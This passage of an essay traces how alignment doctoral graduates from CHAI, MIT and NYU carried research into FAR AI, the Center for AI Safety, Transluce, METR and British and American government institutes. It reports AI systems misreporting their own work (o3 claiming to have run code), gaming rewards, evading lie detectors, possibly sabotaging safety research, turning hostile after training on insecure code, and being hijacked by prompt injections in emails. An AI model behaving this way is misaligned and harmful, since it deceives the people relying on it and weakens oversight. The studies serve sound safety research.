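Gleave managed the 2022 project while affiliated with both Berkeley and FAR AI. The attack is also part of Gleave's Berkeley thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, whose first half is on reward learning and includes the EPIC distance. FAR AI took up the research in both halves. The first jobs it advertised included building reliable versions of algorithms that learn from human feedback and looking for weaknesses in KataGo.

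By late 2023 it had 12 full-time staff and ran a shared office in Berkeley with about 40 members. In January 2026 it planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 and to train at least 20 fellows a year, which would make its training program larger than most university groups. Gleave's interests have also changed. The profile *Adam Gleave* lists his recent focus as finding and removing hidden or deceptive behaviour in frontier models, a subject the thesis abstract does not mention.

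### From MMLU to the Center for AI Safety

Steinhardt and Dawn Song co-chaired the committee for Hendrycks's Berkeley thesis, *Machine Learning Safety* (2022). The year before, Hendrycks and Steinhardt had written a research agenda with Nicholas Carlini and John Schulman. It divides the field into four problems: making systems withstand unusual or hostile conditions, detecting when something is wrong, steering what systems aim for, and reducing the dangers of how people deploy them. Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety with Oliver Zhang in 2022, and the center's *AI Safety Research* still features the agenda.

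His most widely used work at Berkeley is MMLU, a test of what language models know, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and most language models of the time did little better. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%. The researchers estimated that specialists would score about 90% in their own fields.

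Models caught up within four years. A test is *saturated* when the leading models all score around 90% and it can no longer separate them. Some of the remaining gap comes from errors in the test itself. A 2024 review by Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain a mistake, such as a wrong answer key. A model that answered every sound question correctly and missed all the faulty ones would score 93.5%, so a model that scores 95% may just be better at guessing the faulty answers. Old questions also spread across the web and into training data. Developers still use saturated tests to check small models or to make sure that a change has not broken anything, but they stop advertising the scores, and someone writes a harder test.

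Hendrycks told the *New York Times* that the idea for the test Humanity's Last Exam came partly from a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought existing tests were too easy. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI offered $500,000 in prizes for questions at the limit of expert knowledge, and nearly 1,000 people contributed. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents the final 2,500 questions, which include translating an inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient script, and a question about hummingbird tendons.

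| Test | Score near release | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, September 2020 | GPT-3: 43.9% | GPT-4, March 2023: 86.4%; OpenAI's o3, 2025: about 93% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, January 2025 | OpenAI's o1: 9.1% | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025: 37.5%; Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026: 44.4% |

The Gemini scores were achieved without web search or other tools. Scores at release were low partly because the organisers tested each proposed question on several leading models and kept only those that the models failed. Some of the questions are also faulty. In 2025 the nonprofit FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions, and the organisers partly confirmed the problem. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam may therefore level off well below 100%, as they did on MMLU.

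Both tests measure ability rather than safety. They help outsiders judge how fast AI is improving, but they also give companies a target, and a model with a higher score is not necessarily safer. The Center's later benchmarks are closer to the thesis. One, which Emmons co-authored, has 13 measures of ethical behaviour in text-based games, including whether a model deceives others or seeks power. Another, CheatBench (September 2026), measures how often AI agents game their reward. The Center also runs a computing cluster for outside researchers, which provides some of the resources universities lack.

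The Center for AI Safety is best known for a one-sentence statement it published in May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger had suggested the one-sentence format. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed an open letter that March calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The statement proposed no specific action, which made it easy to sign, but it showed that worry about extinction was respectable among leading researchers.

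Public campaigning was new for Hendrycks and was not part of the thesis. Hendrycks has also had ties to companies while campaigning. Musk's company xAI listed Hendrycks as an adviser when it launched in July 2023.

### Steinhardt, Evans and Krueger

Steinhardt launched the nonprofit Transluce in October 2024 with Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher at MIT. Transluce builds open tools for finding out what AI models are doing and why. Its first release included written descriptions of every neuron in one of Meta's smaller Llama models. Language models wrote the descriptions, and the software scored each one by how well it predicted when the neuron would become active.

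In one demonstration, the Llama model claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. The tool revealed activity in neurons linked to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses, where 9:11 does come after 9:8. When the researchers switched off those neurons, the model answered correctly. In April 2025, Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 and found that it often claimed to have done things it could not have done, such as running code on its own laptop.

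Transluce continues the work of Steinhardt's group at Berkeley rather than that of his Stanford thesis on learning from partly corrupted data. In 2022 he and his students used a language model to suggest how two collections of text differ, then checked its suggestions against the texts. Transluce uses much the same method to describe neurons.

Owain Evans worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and now directs Truthful AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, which he gave as an affiliation on a paper in February 2025. At Oxford he had helped create TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The best model of 2021 answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people, and larger models tended to do worse because they had absorbed more of what people wrongly believe. (In 2024, researchers at the Center for AI Safety found that TruthfulQA scores now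 rise closely with general ability, so a better score may reflect knowledge more than honesty.)

The February 2025 paper, by Jan Betley, Evans and others, also concerned what models pick up from their training text. The team trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the model's answers were then harmful or hostile, and some called for AI to enslave people. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant it was, more from the seeming intent behind the code than from the code itself.

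Evans took a research question from Oxford to Truthful AI. His doctoral thesis, in philosophy at MIT, was about inferring people's preferences from their behaviour, which is closer to reward learning than to the work Truthful AI is known for.

Krueger founded Evitable in 2025 to inform and organise the public about large-scale risks from AI. Earlier that year he had co-written a paper on "gradual disempowerment", which argued that people could lose influence over economies and governments as AI replaces them, even if no AI system seizes power. A better training method would not prevent that, so a public campaign is a reasonable response. Evitable takes up the paper's concern, but its campaign does not depend on the methods his students learned at Cambridge.

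### Graduates hired for other work

Lawrence Chan's employer, METR, began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became independent in late 2023. In March 2025 its researchers, with Chan as last author, proposed rating a model by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the figure for the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Another author, David Rein, had led the work on GPQA at NYU, and at METR he continued to work on a closely related problem, how to write tests that stay hard. Chan changed problems when he moved to METR, and the time-horizon method uses nothing from his CHAI paper on people who are still learning what they like.

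At CHAI, Daniel Filan studied whether the neurons in a trained network fall into clusters that mostly connect among themselves. Filan is a research manager at MATS, helping fellows and their mentors with their own projects. Vael Gates's job as head of community at FAR AI is also to support a field rather than to extend a thesis. These jobs draw on what people learn during a doctorate about how research gets done and who is doing it, but Chan, Filan and Gates did not bring a research question, method or artefact with them.

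## Graduates and professors in government

None of the 15 former doctoral students on CHAI's alumni list works for a government, although in November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test frontier models. The institutes mostly hired professors, people from companies and students who came temporarily.

| Person | University link | First dated government role | Latest dated evidence |
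|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Paused a doctorate | UK, April 2023 | Ministerial adviser, February 2024 |
| Yarin Gal | Professor, Oxford | UK research director, September 2023 | In post in 2024 |
| David Krueger | Professor, Cambridge | UK adviser, September 2023 | Left by February 2024 |
| Jade Leung | Doctorate, Oxford | UK, October 2023 | Chief technology officer, November 2024 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Doctorate, Stanford | UK research director, February 2024 | Chief scientist, 2025 |
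| Alexandra Souly | Research at Berkeley | UK, October 2024 | Same |
| Xander Davies | Doctoral student, Oxford | UK, October 2024 | August 2025 |
| Stephen Casper | Doctoral student, MIT | UK research resident, April 2025 | Same |
| Jacob Pfau | Doctoral student, NYU | UK, May 2025 | Same |
| Paul Christiano | Doctorate, Berkeley | US head of AI safety, April 2024 | Adviser, September 2026 |
| Collin Burns | Left a Berkeley doctorate | US director, April 2026 | Removed the same month |

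The dates for Souly, Davies and Pfau come from the affiliations on their papers, so they may have started earlier.

### Britain's recruits

When the investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the UK's new AI taskforce, Rajkumar was the only frontier AI researcher among the roughly 1,500 civil servants in its parent department. That September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that Gal would become research director while keeping his post at Oxford, where he leads a general machine learning group. Of the taskforce's first two professors, only Krueger had a group with alignment as a stated aim.

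Accounts of Krueger's job differ. The taskforce wrote that he would be "working with" it as it planned its research, and Computer Weekly called the role consultative. A biography from the Center for AI Policy calls him a former research director. The taskforce's wording is more reliable, because the same announcement named Gal as research director, not Krueger. Krueger returned to academia and advocacy after six months, according to Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*.

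Leung came from OpenAI, and the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) introduced her as an expert in safety protocols and the governance of frontier AI. Her Oxford doctorate was about who would govern AI, and she worked at the Future of Humanity Institute while writing it. She is therefore the clearest case of someone taking a research question from one of the older alignment institutions into government. In 2025 she became the prime minister's AI adviser.

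Irving came from Google DeepMind. His doctorate was on simulating solids and fluids, and he turned to AI safety later, at OpenAI. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, joined at the same time to lead research on AI's effects on society. The British institute, AISI, still listed Gal, Irving and Summerfield as research directors later in 2024, when it had more than 30 technical researchers. It changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to Ilott and Leung in *Our First Year*.

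Hogarth measured recruitment by adding up the staff's years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three in June 2023 to more than 50 in September and 168 the following January. New graduates add little to this total compared with people from companies, which may help explain why the institute recruited so few people straight from doctorates. Competition from company salaries probably mattered too.

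CHAI's alumni list also misses people who spent time at the center without taking a doctorate there. The taskforce's first report mentions staff with experience at CHAI but does not name them. One person the list misses is Casper. SCAI's *Stephen CASPER* (2025), a profile for a Singapore conference, lists him as a research resident at the British institute, a doctoral student of Hadfield-Menell's at MIT and a former CHAI researcher. He and Davies were the two lead authors of the 2023 survey of RLHF's problems.

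### Testing safeguards

In February 2024 Hogarth listed four areas for testing: misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and safeguards. Much of the work on misuse and autonomy consists of *capability evaluations*, which measure what a model can do, such as helping someone break into a computer. Safeguard tests check whether a model's protections hold up when people try to get round them. The link to alignment groups is easiest to trace in the safeguard tests.

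Souly was the first author of StrongREJECT, the Berkeley benchmark that Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins helped build. By October 2024 she was at the British institute and an author of AgentHarm, which the institute developed with the security company Gray Swan. AgentHarm gives an AI agent 110 harmful tasks, such as finding someone to forge a passport, and scores both whether the agent refuses and how much of each task it completes.

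Suppose an attack gets an agent to accept every task, but the agent then makes mistakes and completes only a fifth of the steps. Counting refusals would suggest that the safeguards had failed completely, while scoring completed steps would give 20%. StrongREJECT had applied the same reasoning to written answers. Souly thus brought both a research question and part of a method from Berkeley to a government institute.

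In February 2025 Casper, Hadfield-Menell, Gal and others published tests of methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. They could undo the effects of leading methods with as few as 16 steps of further training. This matters most for models that anyone can download, since the developer cannot stop users from retraining them.

That August, Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, including Davies, Irving and Gal, tried removing text about dangerous biology from models' training data. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on that subject. But the models could still use the information if somebody put it in the prompt. Filtering would therefore do much less to protect a model that can search the web.

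### Safety cases and debate

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. In March 2024, a month after Hogarth announced Krueger's departure, Krueger and three colleagues published a paper on how to write them for AI. It describes four kinds of argument, which a family could use to argue that a household robot won't hurt their cat: the robot is too weak to hurt it, the cat is behind a locked door, the robot reliably leaves cats alone, or a more trusted AI system judges the robot safe.

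The first argument depends on capability evaluations and no longer holds once the robot is capable enough. The British institute took up safety cases that year. British engineers had long used safety cases, so there is little reason to credit Krueger with the idea.

Irving brought debate, which he had proposed with Christiano and Dario Amodei at OpenAI in 2018. In May 2025 Marie Buhl, Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving combined it with the safety case. They imagined a company using an AI agent for its own safety research and asked what would justify confidence that the agent was not sabotaging the work. Their argument needs four claims:

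1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The work can tolerate occasional errors.

The paper is a sketch, and much of the research needed to support these claims has not been done yet. The second claim is especially hard to support, because a dishonest agent could win if its opponent failed to find the flaw in its argument.

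Pfau had published with Sam Bowman while a doctoral student at NYU, so one of the researchers and some of the experimental evidence on debate came from the university.

In July 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund whose partners included the Canadian government, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The fund invited researchers to work on debate, among other subjects. It lets academics contribute to the institute's agenda without becoming civil servants.

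### The American institute

Christiano, one of RLHF's inventors, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024) dates the announcement to April 16. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes the job as designing and running tests of frontier models, especially for capabilities that affect national security. Christiano earned his doctorate at Berkeley, but not through CHAI.

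The institute's clearest use of a university idea was a test of *agent hijacking*, its term for prompt injection against AI agents. In June 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich, working with a start-up, had released AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces, bank accounts and travel bookings. For example, an agent might have to summarise emails, one of which contains an instruction to send money to a stranger. AgentDojo measures whether the agent completes its task and whether it follows that instruction.

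In January 2025 the American institute published results from testing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while attacks that testers designed for this model worked 81% of the time. A developer who relied on the existing attacks would have badly underestimated the danger.

The institute then added scenarios of its own and tried each attack 25 times. On average, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time, and at least one of the 25 attempts succeeded 80% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost always produce a success. The 80% figure therefore suggests that the agent consistently resisted some of the attacks.

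AgentDojo came from a university and was public, so the government institute could use and extend it for testing without hiring its inventors.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. CAISI continued testing for hijacking, and that September it reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading American models.

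Christiano stayed at CAISI as an adviser. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) announced the role on 9 September 2026 and warned that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk of losing control acceptably low. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, still described him as a senior adviser at CAISI. But he would take no part there in matters concerning OpenAI or in any model evaluations, and evaluations had been the core of his original job. Two months later, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduced him as head of the Alignment Research Center and former head of AI safety at the US institute. This confirms that he no longer has his 2024 title, but not whether he still advises CAISI.

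Of the former students from alignment groups, Burns came closest to running the US center for AI safety. He was chosen as director in April 2026 but was "hired and then fired within days", according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That report fits MeriTalk's account, that officials asked Burns to resign, better than it fits Mitchell's. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science and came from the research nonprofit MITRE. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned in July after three months.

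By November the center had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and still had no permanent director. ABC News put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) described plans for three senior officials to report to White House offices. Critics feared political pressure could alter the center's findings, while others hoped closer ties to the White House would bring it more money and attention. The center had also stopped publishing its research, which makes it much harder for outsiders to see whether it still uses university methods.

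### Brussels and Stuart Russell

Lauro Langosco, first author of the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization from Krueger's Cambridge group, has listed the European Commission's AI Office as an employer on an X profile. The office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Langosco is not in the table because the profile is undated and weaker evidence than an official announcement.

CHAI's best-known influence on governments has been through advice. Russell's report for 2022–23 lists a British Foreign Office consultation on existential risk in January 2023, a meeting at 10 Downing Street in March and meetings with the staff of three US senators in April. It also lists several calls with Members of the European Parliament and Commission negotiators, and describes Russell's involvement as "instrumental" in getting recommender systems classified as "high-risk" under the AI Act.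 Providers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight.

The legislative record supports only part of this. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms on the high-risk list, but negotiators removed them before the final Act of 2024. Another law, the Digital Services Act, requires those platforms to assess the risks their recommender systems create. CHAI may have been right about the draft, but its report gives no evidence of how much Russell contributed to the change.

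The report also overstates the success of a brief that CHAI's Jonathan Stray co-wrote for *Gonzalez v. Google*, a US Supreme Court case on recommendation algorithms. In May 2023, the Court declined to decide how far the law protecting platforms covers recommendations, but the report describes the Court as agreeing that making platforms liable for their users' speech was the wrong way to regulate.

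Russell's work with the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, is easier to confirm. The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system referred to "human-defined objectives". Russell's report lists meetings from January 2023 with OECD officials about revising the definition. That November the OECD replaced the phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives", and Russell co-wrote its public explanation of the change.

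The new wording fits CHAI's concern with unstated objectives, and it clearly covers chatbots trained with RLHF. Many governments had to agree to the revision, so Russell's part in explaining it does not show he was responsible for it. But unlike the high-risk label for recommender systems, the phrase survived the negotiations in Brussels and is in the AI Act's definition of an AI system.

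## Did the training shape the later research?

A group shaped its students' research if they would have done different work without it. A student might otherwise have had another supervisor, chosen another subject or not done a doctorate at all. The effect on the field also depends on whether somebody else would have done the same work at about the same time. Nobody can observe these alternatives, so the evidence has to be indirect.

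If most of a group's graduates go into alignment research, that alone is weak evidence that the training led them there, because many may have arrived already wanting to do it. Suppose that, wherever they study, students who arrive with that goal go into alignment research 80% of the time and other students do so 10% of the time. A group where nine of the ten students arrive with that goal will produce about 7.3 alignment researchers (9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1), and an ordinary AI group with one such student in ten will produce 1.7, even though neither group has changed anyone's mind.

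### Twelve people before and after

The table below compares 12 people's doctoral research with their later work. Nine are on the alumni list of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and finished a computer science or engineering thesis under Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan or Jacob Steinhardt. The other groups have fewer finished theses, so the table adds Collin Burns from Steinhardt's group, Stephen Casper from MIT and Jacob Pfau from NYU. Each has a job elsewhere with a known date, and the table uses their doctoral papers in place of a thesis.

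This rule leaves out Jaime Fernández Fisac, because his main adviser was the control engineer Shankar Sastry, and Lawrence Chan, because CHAI lists his doctorate as unfinished. Fisac clearly continued the research he did as a graduate student, while Chan clearly did not.

CHAI also lists Daniel Filan's doctorate as in progress, but he completed it in spring 2024 with *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024). Counting him among those who left CHAI in 2024 or later weakens one pattern in the job counts, because he went to a nonprofit, while the other four people known to have left in that period went to frontier labs.

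*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) brought together the work on assistance games, the off switch and badly written rewards. One result gives general conditions under which optimizing a fixed but incomplete description of what people want leads to arbitrarily large losses. For example, if a household robot earns points for meals but not for cleaning, and both take time, it will keep taking time from cleaning as long as that produces more meals. Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT still works on assistance games, but it also lists a 2025 paper on video deepfakes.

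Smitha Milli's doctoral work was partly about people whose choices do not match their wishes. For example, someone may ask a robot in the morning not to buy biscuits, then eat them in the evening if they are there. Milli's thesis, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (2022), showed that watching the evening choices cannot reveal the morning preference, but asking people to compare whole menus can. The last part of the thesis applied a related idea to Twitter. It treated "don't show me this" as strong evidence of what users value and used it to estimate how strongly a click or a like indicates value. Milli and colleagues later found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for them. At Meta in 2025, Milli helped build Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons that people in five countries made between AI answers.

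In 2025, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave studied whether training a language model with a lie detector makes it honest or just better at evading the detector. The same year, Sam Toyer and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a language model that reasons for longer is harder to attack. A 2024 paper by Pfau at NYU showed that models can sometimes solve problems by writing rows of meaningless dots in place of reasoning steps.

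Rohin Shah changed subject more completely. After leaving Berkeley, he stopped working on the topic of his thesis, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*.

| Person | Thesis or doctoral subject | Later work | What persisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* | Open-universe assistance games, 2025; video deepfakes, 2025 | Question |
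| Rohin Shah | *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* | Critique of Burns's method, 2023; DeepMind's safety plan, 2025 | Nothing specific |
| Smitha Milli | *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* | Twitter's ranking, 2023; Community Alignment, 2025 | Question |
| Adam Gleave | *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* | Defending Go programs, 2024; lie detectors, 2025 | Question and method |
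| Dan Hendrycks | *Machine Learning Safety* | Humanity's Last Exam, 2025; CheatBench, 2026 | Question and method |
| Sam Toyer | *Robust Task Specification for Learning Systems* | Deliberative Alignment, 2024; reasoning time and attacks, 2025 | Question and artefacts |
| Michael Dennis | Choosing training environments | Genie 2, 2024; minimax regret, 2025 | Question and method |
| Daniel Filan | *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* | Manages research at MATS | Nothing specific |
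| Thanard Kurutach | *Learning, Planning, and Acting with Models* | Joined Cruise, 2021 | No public evidence |
| Collin Burns | What language models know | Weak-to-strong generalization, 2023; unsupervised elicitation, 2025 | Question and part of the method |
| Stephen Casper | Attacking and interpreting neural networks | Filtering training data, 2025; risks of downloadable models, 2025 | Question and method |
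| Jacob Pfau | Hidden reasoning in language models | Safety case based on debate, 2025 | Nothing specific |

Eight of the 12 graduates kept working on a specific question from their training, and five of those also kept at least part of a method. With so few people, the true share who keep a question could be from about 35% to 90%. Casper was almost certain to keep his, since he continued publishing with Hadfield-Menell while at the British institute. Anyone who applies their thesis inside a company without publishing will appear to have dropped it.

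Only Hadfield-Menell still works on assistance games, the center's main theory. Most of the others who continued with a research question from their time there continued with one they had worked on themselves.

Toyer was the hardest to classify. The first half of *Robust Task Specification for Learning Systems* (Toyer, 2024) is about imitation learning, in which a program copies demonstrations. It includes a benchmark of eight simulated tasks, which demonstrates each task in one setting and then changes one feature at a time, such as the colour or position of the blocks. Existing methods generalized poorly, and none of five ways of pretraining the program on images helped consistently. The second half is about attacks on language models and includes the game Tensor Trust and the benchmark StrongREJECT.

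Toyer took his thesis question to OpenAI if the whole thesis is about how to make AI follow a task in conditions unlike its training. The thesis can also be read as covering two separate questions, in which case he dropped the first before leaving Berkeley. In the introduction, Toyer connects the two halves by describing a language model's early training as imitation learning on a huge collection of text. The comparison is fair, but students also have to use a thesis introduction to make several separate papers look like one project. The table lists the question as persisting because OpenAI's later tests of attacks closely resemble the work in the second half.

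### Who arrived already committed

Selection is the simplest rival explanation, and for some students the evidence for it is strong. Gleave spent a year as a quantitative trader before his doctorate. In the acknowledgments of *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, he credits Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, with convincing him to take AI safety seriously as a career. According to his CV, he also finished first of 31 on his master's course. He might well have done good safety research at another university.

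Filan traces his interest to LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed the dangers of advanced AI. By 2016 he had already worked with Marcus Hutter, who supervised Jan Leike and Shane Legg, on whether an AI would rewrite its own goals to make them easier to achieve. Casper and Burns had also worked with alignment researchers before their doctorates. Burns had worked with Steinhardt, and CHAI (2021) lists Casper as an author of a paper by its researchers and former interns, a year before the first of his papers on the MIT group's list.

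Selection explains why Gleave and Filan were in the field, but not what they researched there. A student can want to work on AI safety without having a thesis topic. Gleave spent most of his first year reading and talking to other students, and worried that he was wasting time while they prepared papers for publication. Filan was interested early on in agents that modify themselves, but his thesis is mostly about clusters of neurons.

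Both men give much of the credit to other students. In their acknowledgments, Gleave names Shah, Filan and Hadfield-Menell as people who helped him develop his views on AI safety, and Filan names Hadfield-Menell, Dennis, Gleave and Shah. Acknowledgments tend to be generous, but Filan had given a similar account in 2021, three years before the thesis. He said while introducing a podcast interview that long conversations with Hadfield-Menell had shaped how he saw the field.

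Russell supervised both Gleave and Toyer. Gleave thanks him for "an exceptional amount of freedom", and Toyer is grateful for being able to change direction repeatedly. Students also used that freedom to disagree with each other. Fisac, Hadfield-Menell and others had proposed robots that interpret people's actions as teaching. Milli proved that it is safer for a robot to assume that people simply act on their preferences, even when some of them are teaching. A group that imposed a single theory would probably not have produced both pieces of work.

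### Money from the same funders

Open Philanthropy's funding makes the effect of the training harder to judge because it went to both people and groups. According to the Foresight Institute, Gleave held an Open Philanthropy fellowship during his doctorate. The Center for Human-Compatible AI says Open Philanthropy also funded Milli's postdoc.

Still, shared funding is a weak explanation of what people studied. Gleave and Milli had the same backer, but Gleave went on to study Go programs and Milli social media. Hadfield-Menell thanks ten sources of support, including Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, the National Science Foundation and three American military research agencies, so no single funder is likely to have dictated the thesis.

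Open Philanthropy could test fairly well whether its 2020 fellowships affected what people researched. It turned down most applicants, and those just below the cut were probably very similar to those just above it. If both sets were doing much the same research several years later, the fellowships made little difference to what they studied. The same comparison would work for students whom a university group narrowly admitted or narrowly rejected.

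### Internships and company advice

Some research that seems to have moved from a university to a company started at the company. One example is EPIC, Gleave's distance between reward functions. His thesis describes an internship at DeepMind under Leike, who encouraged him to persist with the problem after a series of disappointing results. Gleave might have given up the idea without Leike, even though it may not have been Leike's.

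Geoffrey Irving, Gleave's second supervisor at DeepMind, introduced him to alignment research on language models. No chapter of Gleave's thesis is about that subject, but it is close to what he studies now. The DeepMind internship was a better predictor of his later work than half of his thesis was.

Other company ties had less influence on the research. Toyer spent a summer at Meta, but none of the four people he thanks for it is among his listed co-authors. Hadfield-Menell was affiliated with OpenAI by 2018, two years after the first paper on assistance games. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) drew on law and economics instead. It starts from the premise that no contract can cover everything. Law and custom fill the gaps in contracts between people, but nothing comparable fills the gaps in a robot's reward function. Gillian Hadfield was a professor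 of law and economics affiliated with CHAI, and parts of the paper went into Hadfield-Menell's thesis. A university center was well placed to make this contribution, which an engineering company might not have thought of.

Dennis's links with Google go back to his doctorate. Google lists among its publications a 2020 paper on environment design by Dennis and colleagues, which came out three years before he joined DeepMind. Company influence on Filan was less formal. He thanks Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, who both worked at AI companies for most of those years, for early conversations that shaped his research. Ideas also moved from universities to companies. Erdem Bıyık, then a doctoral student at Stanford, spent a 2021 internship at Google adapting his robot-learning algorithms to recommender systems, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

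Company scientists therefore affected several theses, but only one of these cases, EPIC, offers good evidence that an internship supported a major part of the thesis.

### When language models changed everyone's work

Students and graduates may also have moved in the same direction because the whole field did. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and language models soon became the obvious thing to study. If that explains the later work, research at universities and companies should have changed at about the same time.

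CHAI took up language models gradually. Russell's report lists 22 different works by Russell and the center's graduate students for the year to April 2023, and only one title mentions language models. Papers take months to write and publish, so most of these projects must have begun before ChatGPT. Tensor Trust followed later in 2023, then StrongREJECT and the experiments on manipulative chatbots in 2024. CHAI's students also kept working on older subjects, including the assistant that builds houses in Minecraft.

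The MIT group's list is more useful because it covers several years.

| Year | Papers listed | Titles that mention language models |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 0 |
| 2023 | 10 | 2 |
| 2024 | 6 | 2 |
| 2025 | 8 | 2 |

Counting papers by title understates the change. The count excludes the 2025 paper on open-universe assistance games, although its method uses a language model at every step. Three papers from 2022 and 2023 concern recommender systems or their users' preferences, and no later paper does. Still, the release of ChatGPT cannot explain a good deal of the group's work, including its work on policy.

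Language models often changed researchers' methods but not their questions. Hadfield-Menell's group used them to infer a shopper's goals, Micah Carroll went from studying recommender systems that manipulate viewers to chatbots that manipulate users, and Toyer found new ways for an AI system to misunderstand its task. The arrival of language models is a good explanation for why so many people changed their tools in the same few years, but it doesn't explain well why these three studied such different problems.

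### People who changed direction at Berkeley

The best evidence of influence comes from people who began with another subject, because their later research can be compared with their earlier work. Shah started his doctorate on program synthesis, which means getting a computer to write a program from a description of what it should do. He joined CHAI in his fourth year, and by January 2021 he was on DeepMind's safety team, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021).

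But the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) says that Shah joined after becoming convinced that building safe, aligned AI was important, so CHAI did not convince him. It let him work on alignment without leaving the university, and gave him supervisors who knew the field and two or three years to publish in it. Without CHAI, he might have finished his original doctorate and moved to alignment later, as Irving did, or gone directly to a nonprofit. Either route would probably have delayed him, but it is hard to believe that either would have kept him out of the field.

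Milli is a stronger case. Milli traces an interest in learning objectives to 2016, when Russell criticised AI's "standard model", in which researchers assume the objective they wrote down is correct. Milli was then an undergraduate at Berkeley, went on to write a thesis on the subject, and was still studying what people want from AI nearly ten years later. The account includes a named source and a date, and the question is narrow enough that a student could easily have chosen another. Measuring influence from the first day of a doctorate would miss this case, because a Berkeley professor was responsible for Milli's commitment to the subject before the doctorate began.

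Hadfield-Menell turned towards AI safety at Berkeley, where he started in 2013 after a master's degree at MIT. CHAI did not exist yet, so the early influence came from his advisers. Dennis worked in theoretical computer science before joining CHAI.

Of the 12, four changed direction at Berkeley (Shah, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Dennis) and four had links to the field before their doctorates (Gleave, Filan, Casper and Burns). Three people in each group kept their research questions. If prior commitment were the main reason research persists, the second group should have kept theirs more often. The sample is very small, but it gives no support to the idea that only people who arrived committed keep going.

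For the other four, there is too little evidence to say. It can also be hard to credit a single group. Hendrycks, for example, is on CHAI's alumni list, but neither co-chair of his thesis committee is on its faculty list.

### Counting authors and citations

It is hard to tell from these histories how the field as a whole would have differed without the groups. One way to estimate this is to count papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that about 30,000 articles on AI safety had appeared from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research. At an average of 5,000 a year, the 32 papers that CHAI's students published in the year to April 2023 would be less than 1% of a year's total. But the Observatory's definition of safety is much broader than alignment, and a count gives a minor workshop paper the same weight as the paper that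 introduced assistance games.

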